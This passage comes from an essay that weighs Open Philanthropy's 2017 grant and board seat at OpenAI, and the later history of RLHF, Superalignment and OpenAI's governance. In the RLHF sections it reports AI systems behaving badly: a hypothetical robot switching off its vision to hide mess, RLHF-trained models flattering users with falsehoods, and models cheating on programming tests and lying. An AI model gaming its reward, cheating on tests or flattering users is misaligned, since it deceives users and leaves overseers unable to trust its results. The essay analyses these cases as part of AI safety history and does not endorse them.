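Even a small part of the staff effect could do substantial harm. If every year lost raises the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and the grant accounts for a tenth of the staff effect, then the grant would have lost between 18 days and about three and a half months, and raised the risk by 0.05 to 0.3 percentage points. The grant would be worthwhile only if the extra attention to alignment at one company lowered the risk for the whole world by more than that. Both assumptions are invented, and someone who thinks a year of delay is worth very little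 will calculate much less harm. But the grant is no longer an obviously good trade once the staff effect is included.

"5% more focused on alignment" is also vague. If OpenAI had been spending 10% of its effort on alignment, a 5% increase could mean a rise to 10.5% or, if it meant percentage points, to 15%. Neither figure measures the quality of the work. Laing similarly questioned what a focus on alignment achieves inside an organization that is mainly building more powerful systems. He was inclined to think that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus did good, but he was so unsure that he said a decent counterargument could change his mind. When he heard Greenblatt's figure for the staff, he said it would make him think even worse of the grant.

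Greenblatt responded to the staffing problem by arguing that these people had probably done more good than harm overall, through safety research and the influence they acquired. He did not defend their capabilities work on its own merits. His position is coherent, but it makes the defense of the grant depend on a judgment about dozens of careers, most of which would have happened without the grant.

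The evidence for the seat's benefits is weaker than the evidence for its drawbacks. Greenblatt cited OpenAI's emphasis on alignment as an example of the seat's effects, but didn't trace it to anything Karnofsky did. OpenAI had other reasons to work on alignment. Christiano was already a researcher there when Open Philanthropy announced the grant, and he led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021. Karnofsky visited every week and may well have helped that team get people and money, but it seems just as plausible that the team would have grown in much the same way without him.

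### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

Defenders of the grant seemed to get a more concrete result on the day of this exchange, when OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to align AI systems much more intelligent than people. Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike would lead the team, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. A forum member wrote that OpenAI was going to spend 20% of its compute on alignment over the next four years, so the grant had, on the face of it, succeeded.

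That misread OpenAI's offer, which was for 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. Will Aldred pointed this out on the forum in November 2023, and noted that the computing power used for training AI was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's supply grew at that rate and the team kept using the same fifth of the 2023 supply, the team's share would be 4.8% after one year, 1.1% after two, 0.3% after three and less than 0.1% after four. OpenAI's total supply may have grown more slowly, but the team's share would have shrunk quickly at any plausible rate.

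It was still a large commitment by the standards of safety research in 2023, but OpenAI does not seem to have kept it. Leike resigned in May 2024 and went to Anthropic. According to Fortune (2024), he said it had become clear that management did not intend to give his team the resources it had promised. Sutskever left the same month, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

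Defenders could point out that Toner was a director when OpenAI made the promise and had been gone for six months by the time Leike complained that it was empty. Perhaps a board that still included her would have asked where the computing power was, which would make the episode an argument for the seat, or at least for keeping it. But nobody in the forum discussion connected the promise to her or to Karnofsky. Sutskever was a co-founder and a director, and he had every reason to want resources for a team he was going to lead. The promise adds little to the case for the grant, because he could have obtained it by himself and OpenAI did not honor it.

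### Whether the grant was an obvious mistake

Leike's departure set off the sharpest argument about the grant so far. In May 2024 a critic on a forum popular in the AI-risk community wrote that the grant was a mistake, that people should have recognized this in 2017, and that everyone involved should lose standing. The critic argued that OpenAI was clearly not putting safety ahead of capabilities, and that this had always been the most likely outcome because companies and people rarely turn down great profits and power. Promises to turn them down, the critic added, deserve skepticism when nobody can enforce them. The critic wanted third parties to re-examine the major decisions that Karnofsky and Christiano had influenced.

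A defender of the grant replied that the case for it had never been that OpenAI should go faster, and that "OpenAI is bad" was not enough to show that the grant was bad. The critic then argued more specifically that the seat had achieved little, since the board had been unable to get rid of Altman, and that the grant had helped OpenAI look safer than it was and encouraged people to take jobs there. The critic added that the grant might have brought AGI nearer, and that $30 million could have funded an organization the size of MIRI for about ten years at its 2017 budget or four at its 2020 budget, or bought several years of Super Bowl advertisements about AI risk.

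Open Philanthropy had billions of dollars behind it and could have funded both MIRI and OpenAI, so the grant did not take money away from MIRI in any simple sense. The comparison with other uses of the money would be a serious objection if the funder were a small charity. The defender focused on the board seat. When the board dismissed Altman, bettors thought he might well stay out. If he had, the critic would hardly call the effect on OpenAI's governance underwhelming. So it could not have been obvious in 2017 that a seat would be useless.

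This is a good answer to the charge that the grant was *obviously* bad. The board seat carried real power, nearly enough to remove the head of the world's most prominent AI company, and losing a close contest does not make the original decision foolish. The critic conceded a little ground but replied that Open Philanthropy had known OpenAI much better than the average bettor.

Altman's dismissal is a weaker answer to the charge that the seat achieved little. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but OpenAI's work depended on employees and investors who could take their skills and money elsewhere, so that right was worth much less in practice if the staff objected. The dismissal may also have made matters worse. One participant in the earlier forum discussion, writing the day after it happened, still thought the seat had been a good bet, but worried that Altman and Brockman would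 either start a less careful laboratory or return and remove the directors who cared about safety. Altman did return, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

Someone else in the May 2024 argument suggested that the best proof that OpenAI's later conduct was predictable would be that people had predicted it at the time. Ben Hoffman had attacked the grant in 2017, but his case did not depend on OpenAI becoming a business that could not resist its profits. In March 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit with no product to sell, but by July, about four months after Karnofsky became a director, its leaders were discussing a for-profit company. Anyone could have raised the critic's general warning about unenforceable promises in 2017, and Open Philanthropy's published terms contained no answer to it.

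The critic made one factual error, reading the grant page as taking seriously the idea of giving AGI to everyone. The defender quoted the passage in which Open Philanthropy distanced itself from that idea, and the critic accepted that the passage could be a polite disagreement. The exchange is typical of the dispute, in which people who agreed that OpenAI had become less careful still disagreed about whether the grant was to blame.

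### Whether anyone could have kept the seat

Some people who liked the original deal thought the mistake came later. One wrote that spending $30 million on a board seat at what would become the leading AGI company still did not seem such a bad decision, and that losing the seat was what "killed all value of this deal." At the start of 2023, about half the board seemed to care about AI safety, but a year later that group had lost its place on the board. The writer was surprised at how little anyone had done to protect such an asset.

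A well-informed participant in another discussion thought this got the history backwards. Altman had co-founded OpenAI, recruited for it, designed its unusual structure and voted for the directors who later dismissed him. He could have raised $30 million elsewhere or paid it himself. Open Philanthropy had a seat because he offered one, and according to this participant, who checked with the foundation, hardly anyone noticed when the arrangement lapsed after three years. On this account, the directors who worried about AI risk only ever had the power Altman gave them, and there was little they could have done when OpenAI became enormously valuable and he wanted it back.

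This explains why the directors trusted Altman for so long, but it is less convincing as a claim that they had no options. The same participant estimated that directors who were worried about AI risk, or at least not bound to Altman, may have been close to a majority of the board at the end of 2020. Others disputed the count because it was unclear how worried Sutskever and D'Angelo had been at the time. If the count is roughly right, the best time to strengthen the board was then, before ChatGPT, when Altman had less money and fame behind him. Around that time, the future founders of Anthropic unsuccessfully asked the board to remove him.

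Another participant listed things that the directors and their backers could have tried earlier. They could have asked Altman for more safeguards while he was still willing to grant them, sought advice from people experienced in corporate politics, and publicly made their support conditional on directors and employees being free to criticize OpenAI. In the weeks before his dismissal, Altman was trying to get Toner off the board because she had co-written an academic paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. A public agreement protecting such criticism would have made that harder for him to justify.

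All these remedies would have required Open Philanthropy to treat its partner as a possible opponent in 2017, when it was trying to build trust. Its published case for the grant relied on persuasion, so Karnofsky needed good relations with OpenAI's leaders and could not easily have prepared for a fight with them at the same time.

### What insiders could not say

The people who know most about what Karnofsky and Toner achieved have often been unable or unwilling to talk. Directors normally keep a board's discussions confidential. Former employees faced stronger pressure to stay quiet. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of *Vox* reported that OpenAI had threatened to take back equity they had already earned if they criticized the company. Altman said he had not known about this, and Piper then reported that his signature was on the relevant documents. OpenAI said it would stop.

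These promises not to criticize, called nondisparagement agreements, bias the record in OpenAI's favor. If Karnofsky's presence had made OpenAI visibly more careful, former staff could have said so without risking their equity. They might have lost a great deal by saying that managers had listened to him politely and ignored him, if that was what happened. The lack of detailed complaints from before 2024 is therefore weak evidence that the seat worked. The lack of detailed success stories is slightly stronger evidence that it didn't, although confidentiality would have suppressed many of those too.

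Critics also cite the nondisparagement agreements as a failure of the board seat. When somebody raised the subject with Karnofsky in 2022, after he had left the board, he said he did not know whether OpenAI used such agreements and had not signed one himself. One critic complained that he could have asked his contacts at OpenAI, or asked Toner to look into it, and that if Open Philanthropy's aim was to influence OpenAI from the inside, it had done so badly. The complaint has some merit. A director responsible for watching over safety and governance would want to know whether employees could speak about either, and a journalist brought OpenAI's terms to public attention.

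### Second thoughts and a new director

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. That July, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the host asked whether the pressure on arrangements such as OpenAI's had disillusioned him with clever corporate structures. Karnofsky said he was "less positive" about them than he had been, though he did not think they were useless. Around 2020 he had been "kind of desperate" for something solid to do about AI, and changing how a company was governed appealed to him because it seemed hard to undo. He now saw it as a big risk because such schemes can go wrong in unexpected ways and provoke a backlash.

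Karnofsky was talking about corporate structures in general, so he was not retracting his verdict on the grant. But the seat was valuable only because OpenAI had such a structure, which let directors with no financial stake overrule the business. He also said that safety-minded people who had joined the company that seemed to need them most, rather than the most responsible one, tended to feel worse about how it had gone. Both remarks favor Anthropic, where he works and in which his wife holds shares worth a great deal of money, and he told listeners to take his incentives into account.

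Meanwhile OpenAI was again appointing directors who knew about AI safety. OpenAI (2024) announced in August that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies the safety and robustness of AI systems, was joining its board. Christiano followed in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, said he had become a director of the Foundation, which controls the company, and a non-voting observer on the company's own board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported less precisely that he was joining both boards. He also joined Kolter on the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI.

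Neither appointment involved a grant from Open Philanthropy. That lends some support to the reader of Hoffman's 2017 essay who suspected that OpenAI might have given Karnofsky a seat without a grant because it valued his advice. The comparison is loose because OpenAI had different reasons to want such directors by 2026. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent a year reviewing its restructuring and had obtained commitments about its governance. Still, a defender can no longer assume that a grant was the only way to get a seat.

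Christiano tried to avoid the endorsement problem Hoffman had described. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge the company by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, but he was joining because he thought OpenAI could lower that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. Some of his peers were unconvinced, including a safety researcher who was disappointed by the news and said that past ties to OpenAI had led people in the field, the researcher included, to behave with less integrity.

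So far Christiano has spoken more freely than Toner could. In November 2026, two months after his appointment, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Of the AI laboratories' work on better algorithms, he said, "I think they should stop that right now." Toner's much milder criticism had led Altman to seek her removal. Christiano has been able to say such things in public and remain on the board, an advantage that the 2017 seat did not secure, but OpenAI has not stopped the work.

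## The argument that OpenAI drew machine learning researchers toward alignment

Yudkowsky and Bostrom were outsiders to machine learning, and many people in the field dismissed their warnings. By 2026 Christiano, a well-known machine learning researcher, could give similar warnings while helping to oversee one of the leading AI companies. Some defenders of OpenAI's founding partly credit OpenAI for this change. They argue that OpenAI, as a respected employer, made alignment a normal subject for the rest of the field by hiring alignment researchers and publishing their work.

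Hoffman had feared that OpenAI would draw talent and attention away from alignment. If the defenders are right, it instead brought in people MIRI could never have reached.

### The reputation of AI risk in 2017

Comments on Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* suggest that machine learning researchers had little respect for alignment. One commenter wrote that most of them saw people who worried about superintelligence as "uneducated cranks addled by sci fi." The commenter knew a member of a top research group who was less worried about superintelligence than about being murdered by the people who feared it. Another commenter had the impression that researchers thought such people did not deserve a serious conversation.

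The startup employee who doubted that the models of the day could lead to superintelligence disagreed that the alignment problem was ridiculed. Colleagues at the startup had debated it over lunch and expected it to become serious eventually. These are all anecdotes, but they suggest that contempt for the subject was common in 2017, though far from universal.

One commenter thought OpenAI would affect the distant future mainly by speeding up basic research, which might be slightly good or modestly bad, and by changing the culture of research, which the commenter called "a fairly big positive." The commenter doubted that funding OpenAI was the best use of so much money. Another thought that OpenAI's free software tools had made the world slightly worse by speeding up AI, but that OpenAI might make up for it by using its growing reputation to spread concern about safety.

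Others later explained how the culture might change. In August 2020 Adam Shimi asked on LessWrong whether OpenAI's work would unintentionally increase the risk of catastrophe. One respondent said that OpenAI was making it normal to talk about AI safety, arguing that researchers listen to authorities and that to become an authority in AI "you need a shiny demo." Another respondent, who had worked at MIRI, suggested that many researchers care mostly about technical problems and pick up their views on larger questions from the people they eat lunch with. If so, working alongside alignment researchers at a laboratory might change their minds without any formal argument.

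Both explanations are plausible. If the first is right, though, OpenAI could gain this kind of authority only by doing the capabilities research its critics feared, because impressive demonstrations come from that research.

### *Concrete Problems* and its Google authors

Defenders can point to a famous early example of respectable safety research with an OpenAI author. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described accidents that might happen with ordinary machine learning systems, and suggested experiments that researchers could start at once. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office cleaning robot:

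- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it should throw away candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones, but it can't ask people about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** it should try out ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
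- **Distributional shift:** habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues deliberately left superintelligence aside. They thought extreme scenarios were unnecessary for a useful discussion of accidents and could make it speculative and imprecise. A researcher who found Yudkowsky's warnings absurd could still work on reward hacking. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a guide to the subject, calls *Concrete Problems* a landmark.

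OpenAI deserves little of the credit, however. Three of the six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Christiano at Berkeley. Only John Schulman was at OpenAI, which was then six months old. Google was already paying people to make alignment respectable, and it would probably have continued if OpenAI had never existed.

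OpenAI brought several of these people together. Amodei and Christiano were there by mid-2017, and Olah later led a team there that studied what happens inside neural networks. A defender can argue that they achieved more as colleagues than they would have apart, but the evidence for this has to come from their later work.

### Learning from people's preferences

The most influential part of that work was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, which works well if the designer can write down a formula for success, such as the score in a game. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a clean table, let alone honesty or kindness. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had the system learn the reward from people's choices instead.

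In their method, a person watches two clips of the system's behavior, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It scores each moment of a clip and adds the scores up. If two clips have totals of *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is

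eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

With totals of 3 and 1, the prediction is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. This lowers the prediction from 88% to 84%.

The system meanwhile trains to earn as much predicted reward as it can. The researchers show people clips of its new behavior and use their answers to improve the reward model. Continuing to do this during training turned out to be important. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start, one system playing the video game *Pong* learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, because the reward model had captured only part of what people wanted. The system kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely.

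The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did. With 700 comparisons, it came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The method did less well on Atari games, where people made 5,500 comparisons per game, and it never got past the first level of *Q\*bert* with human feedback.

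Of the paper's six authors, Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg were at DeepMind, and Tom Brown listed no employer. Eighteen months after OpenAI's launch, which Yudkowsky said had replaced cooperation with a contest, the two laboratories were publishing alignment research together. He was talking about cooperation over AGI itself, so this does not refute him, but it supports the defenders by showing that rivalry had not ended all cooperation. The list of authors also weakens the defenders' case, because it shows that DeepMind already had people who wanted to do this research.

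### From backflips to ChatGPT

Christiano wanted to apply the method to language models, which learn to write by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. A prototype in 2017 was disappointing. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, built a larger team, which finished its first project in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and Leike replaced Christiano in 2021.

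*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) then applied RLHF to the kinds of requests that OpenAI's customers made. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good example answers for its language model GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked the models' answers to provide data for a reward model. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

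The contractors preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from text the user supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was also somewhat less likely than GPT-3 to produce abusive text when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased on two standard tests.

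Ouyang and colleagues described this as progress on alignment, and in one sense it was, because GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, while InstructGPT usually attempted the task the user intended. They acknowledged that they had aligned it with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than with human values in general. But the technique was also commercially valuable, because it let a small model please customers more than a model a hundred times its size.

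Schulman, the only *Concrete Problems* author from OpenAI, went on to lead the creation of ChatGPT, according to Stanford HAI's *John Schulman*. Much of ChatGPT came from WebGPT, an earlier project that let a language model browse the internet. A member of the team later described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web." According to *What just happened?*, a critical history from 2026 by a researcher who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, Schulman presented WebGPT partly as alignment research, because a model that can look things up should be more honest. That was enough to attract several people who cared about alignment.

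OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By one estimate, it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application up to that time. Alignment research had entered the mainstream of AI as part of a product that set off a rush of investment.

### Christiano's defense of RLHF

Christiano (2023) defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published two months after ChatGPT's release. Part of his defense was close to the argument about research culture. He wrote that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they had no interest in what might go wrong if someone did. He expected plenty to go wrong, because people are bad at judging the consequences of complicated actions and an AI might behave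 well only until it was too powerful for anyone to correct. He worked on RLHF to show others that the basic method was practical, so that they would start working on its flaws.

He also argued that more ambitious proposals need the same parts. In a proposal called debate, for example, AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge, and researchers would still have to teach the systems to win the judge's approval. He thought that a field that had never made a simple method work would struggle with a complicated one. But he rejected the idea that all progress on RLHF was progress on alignment, and thought each project had to show that it addressed an important way AI could fail.

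On the downside, he guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He thought RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' income, and that someone else would have developed it once it was. He also thought that holding it back would have left people underestimating what AI could do, so progress would have come more suddenly later.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave the strongest reply. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3, which had been available for more than two years, and ChatGPT, which had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities research. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not realized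 how good language models already were. He thought OpenAI could have had much the same success by training the model to imitate good conversations, without reinforcement learning.

Two pieces of evidence critics have used against this claim are weaker than they look. Ouyang and colleagues reported that a small InstructGPT model beat the much larger GPT-3, which had not been trained on examples of good answers. *What just happened?* cites this result but treats the larger model as if it had been, so the improvement it attributes to RLHF also includes the benefit of imitating those examples. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, whose erratic behavior he thought made it unviable as a product, but he was relying on another forum member's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF.

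A more useful result from the InstructGPT research is that contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a baseline that had only imitated examples. That advantage is sizable, but it does not show how many customers a chatbot without RLHF would have attracted. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, also came to think RLHF was essential. *What just happened?* quotes him as admitting that he had expected DeepMind's own attempt to fail, and as adding, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Christiano probably underestimated how much RLHF helped turn language models into products.

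His argument about the size of the delay was stronger. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so another $10 billion would increase it by 2% to 5%. Christiano thought this might bring AGI forward by a week or two, and that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, the delay would have been one to four weeks. Habryka thought investment attracted by ChatGPT was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it would go toward AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse, which an estimate in weeks would not capture.

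All of this is far less than Greenblatt's guess of six months to three years, but that guess covered everything OpenAI's employees with effective-altruist motives had done, including building the large models that RLHF made usable. Someone could therefore accept Christiano's defense of RLHF and still think the group OpenAI brought together had done great harm.

In a later comment, Christiano conceded the objection he found most compelling, that most of the research meant to follow RLHF had not worked well with GPT-3. He had justified RLHF mainly as a first step, so if researchers could not take the next steps until models improved, starting early gained them less than he had hoped.

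### How well RLHF has served alignment

RLHF succeeded in spreading alignment methods. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it the foundational technique of current alignment and reports that all the leading laboratories use it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that in one extension by other researchers, an AI judges the answers according to written principles, known as a constitution, which makes feedback cheaper and may help with tasks too hard for people to judge.

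It is more doubtful that the method does what its inventors hoped. It works only if people can recognize a good answer and the reward model represents their preferences accurately. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) describes two ways the method can fail. People tend to reward flattery, so models learn to agree with them even when that means saying something false. Developers also combine everyone's ratings into a single score, which favors majority opinions.

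Besides these faults in what the models learn, their safety training may not last. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an attacker can undo it fairly easily with a little more training or by removing selected neurons. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) therefore describes RLHF as a way of adapting a model to a purpose, not a guarantee of safety. RLHF could guarantee safety only if people's ratings could lead the training to remove every unsafe ability the model had learned from its original data.

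People who work on the most capable models are more optimistic about the results. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become better aligned by several measures as they have become more capable, though not fast enough to match the rising stakes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but still considers the problem hard and unsolved.

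Leike, who worked on RLHF from the beginning, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that nobody could have been sure alignment would survive the growing use of reinforcement learning. Early models trained heavily with it showed worrying behavior. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Leike nonetheless thought that alignment increasingly looked solvable, though he told Transformer, for *No, alignment isn't solved*, that this didn't mean it had been solved.

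RLHF has made today's models better behaved. That counts somewhat in OpenAI's favor, but critics of the founding worried mostly about systems whose work people can no longer judge, and RLHF is seriously weak there because it relies on human ratings. Leike and the Anthropic researcher also both work for a company that needs alignment to be achievable.

### Whether alignment changed in becoming popular

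*What just happened?* treats the popularity of RLHF as a sign of failure. It argues that the line between alignment and capabilities research disappeared as alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic built better products and called it safety. On this view, OpenAI made alignment respectable by changing what the word meant. A machine learning researcher in 2022 could work on "alignment" by making a chatbot more helpful, without thinking about the dangers that had worried Yudkowsky.

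This is a serious objection to using the spread of RLHF as evidence that researchers' concerns had changed, but it is less convincing as an account of everyone's motives. In a 2022 forum argument, one critic accused OpenAI's alignment researchers of never really asking whether a project might do more harm than good. Christiano replied that people working on WebGPT had discussed its risks with him early on, and that he had found the case against it weak. The critic withdrew the accusation. Even so, researchers who take a danger seriously can still be wrong about it or let their employer's interests influence them.

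*What just happened?* gives an example of that influence. Its author reread Shimi's 2020 question and found that they had voted strongly against it, probably out of fear that such questions would alienate OpenAI. The author also found no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his years there. A respected laboratory can bring its staff closer to alignment researchers and also make those researchers reluctant to criticize it.

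There are better signs that the subject has become normal. In December 2025 researchers held an alignment workshop in San Diego just before NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, where Gleave (2025), in *AI in 2025*, spoke about deception and other harms from AI. Such a workshop would be harder to imagine in the world Hoffman's commenters described. But by then millions of people had seen from ChatGPT what AI could do, and the models had begun to misbehave in ways anyone could study. Alignment might have become respectable for those reasons alone.

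### Whether the researchers could have worked elsewhere

OpenAI deserves credit for its alignment research only to the extent that the same people would have done less without it. Shimi proposed comparing the actual world with one in which OpenAI didn't exist but its researchers did. The answer most favorable to the researchers came from someone who otherwise leaned toward thinking OpenAI harmful, because it seemed to be pursuing AGI as fast as possible and by a different route from DeepMind's. But this respondent was very grateful for the money and engineers OpenAI gave people like Christiano and Olah, and thought they would probably have had less support elsewhere.

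The main alternatives to OpenAI were Google Brain and DeepMind. Amodei and Olah worked at Google Brain when they wrote *Concrete Problems*. Google Brain also rehired Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher on how to fool AI systems with doctored inputs. One of Hoffman's commenters thought Goodfellow had left OpenAI because Google cared more about security. Another had asked Goodfellow, and reported that he left because his closest collaborators were at Google. Either way, an able researcher could do this kind of work at Google.

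DeepMind had Leike and Legg, but it was not an easy place to expand alignment research. According to *What just happened?*, DeepMind's safety team had trouble recruiting around 2018 and mostly hired people without a conventional background in machine learning. The company's leaders were less interested in language models than in training AI in virtual worlds. Christiano and Irving would probably have had to wait longer there for the models they wanted to study.

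Amodei argued that safety researchers needed stronger models, ones capable of a meaningful conversation about human values, and he led the work on scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3. Critics who think OpenAI's rapid work on these models brought AGI closer will not count better access to them as a benefit.

Irving's career shows how the same people could spread both alignment and capabilities research. When he moved to DeepMind, he persuaded the company to take language models seriously. *What just happened?* quotes Mallaby's account, in which Irving warned his new colleagues that they had to catch up. He helped start DeepMind's first large language model in 2020, then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. OpenAI had helped bring an alignment method to DeepMind while also giving it a reason to race.

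This weakens Christiano's argument that somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway. Before ChatGPT, the other laboratories known for using it on chatbots were Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, and DeepMind, where Irving led the work. Christiano argued that Schulman, an expert in reinforcement learning, would have turned to something similar, but Habryka replied that Schulman was partly motivated by safety. Someone outside this circle would surely have tried it eventually, but it is unclear from the record when.

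### Who stayed and who left

Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on WebGPT, gave the fullest public description of the company's alignment staff. In 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, he published a partial defense of the company as a list of common impressions, some accurate and some mistaken. He estimated that OpenAI had about 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy.

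By that count, about a fifth of OpenAI's researchers worked on alignment, a large share for a subject that many in the field had recently thought foolish. Habryka questioned the count of 30 because it included projects such as WebGPT and InstructGPT, which he considered capabilities research. He put the figure at about 10 full-time researchers, perhaps a little fewer.

Hilton also offered some direct evidence that OpenAI changed people's minds. Most employees had not joined mainly to reduce the risk of human extinction, but some had since come to care about it, and some capabilities researchers were looking for ways to help with alignment. Sutskever, the chief scientist, had recently started to spend half his time on safety, and the following year he helped lead the Superalignment team. He is the defenders' best example if OpenAI's alignment researchers persuaded him, but Hilton did not explain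 what changed Sutskever's mind or say how many others had changed theirs.

Hilton addressed a common belief that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. At the end of 2020, the main alignment team apart from Olah's had seven members. Four were still at OpenAI in 2022, and none had gone to Anthropic. But most of OpenAI's research on the insides of neural networks stopped when Olah left.

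Habryka accepted the count but thought it misleading. It covered only one team, and many people who had come to OpenAI because of safety worked in engineering and other roles. A substantial number of them followed Amodei to Anthropic. Hilton later regretted bringing up the split, because he had not been able to explain it properly.

Altman and OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had reviewed a draft of Hilton's list. By 2024, after leaving the company, Hilton was less sure what its leaders had believed or cared about. In March 2026 he added that many of his claims about OpenAI were no longer true and warned that its leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements. His figures are still useful for 2022, but they do not show that the company's commitment would last. OpenAI has since dissolved the Superalignment team and, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its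 mission alignment team*, a smaller team of seven whose job was to promote the company's mission.

### Whether Anthropic counts for or against OpenAI

Anthropic is the most important result of OpenAI bringing safety-minded researchers together. Dario Amodei, Olah and Brown helped found it, and Leike and Schulman joined later. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Cofounder Quits to Join Rival Started by Other Defectors* described Schulman's 2024 move as the departure of another safety researcher.

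A defender can count Anthropic as a benefit of OpenAI's founding. OpenAI gave Anthropic's founders a place to meet, experience in building large models and a reputation that helped them raise money, all of which they used to start a company that put more emphasis on safety. Even the highly critical *What just happened?* credits Anthropic with valuable early research on how neural networks work internally, and with holding back its chatbot, Claude, until after ChatGPT's release. Without OpenAI, these researchers might have remained scattered among Google and the universities, with less influence over how companies build AI.

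Critics answer that OpenAI's founding added another competitor to the race. Amodei had led the scaling of OpenAI's models, and *What just happened?* argues that in doing so he helped create the danger that Anthropic now cites as its reason for staying at the frontier. It also argues that Anthropic blurred the meaning of alignment from the start. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general-purpose AI assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly, although the assistant was also the forerunner of a commercial product.

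Crediting OpenAI with Anthropic is awkward because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about how it was run. Nobody in 2015 could reasonably have defended the launch by predicting that OpenAI's best researchers would leave to start a rival. As a judgment of results, though, the defense is legitimate, and it depends on whether a careful company at the frontier reduces the danger more than it adds to it by competing. People who think Google or another company would have reached AGI soon anyway can reasonably welcome Anthropic, but anyone who accepts Hoffman's argument against a second laboratory has to apply the same reasoning to a third.

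## The argument that OpenAI kept Google from controlling advanced AI alone

OpenAI's founders thought DeepMind's lead was dangerous. If one company built AGI while everyone else was far behind, nobody could make it share the benefits or stop it from misusing its power. On this view, OpenAI was worth founding even if it did nothing special for alignment, because it would give Google a rival. Hoffman, who argued against a second laboratory, saw DeepMind's lead as a safeguard because a laboratory with no close rival has time to stop and check its work.

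### What the founders feared

Altman had Google in mind months before OpenAI launched. *Introducing OpenAI* did not mention Google, but the founders' private emails did, and many of those emails became public during Musk's lawsuit. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 25, 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first."

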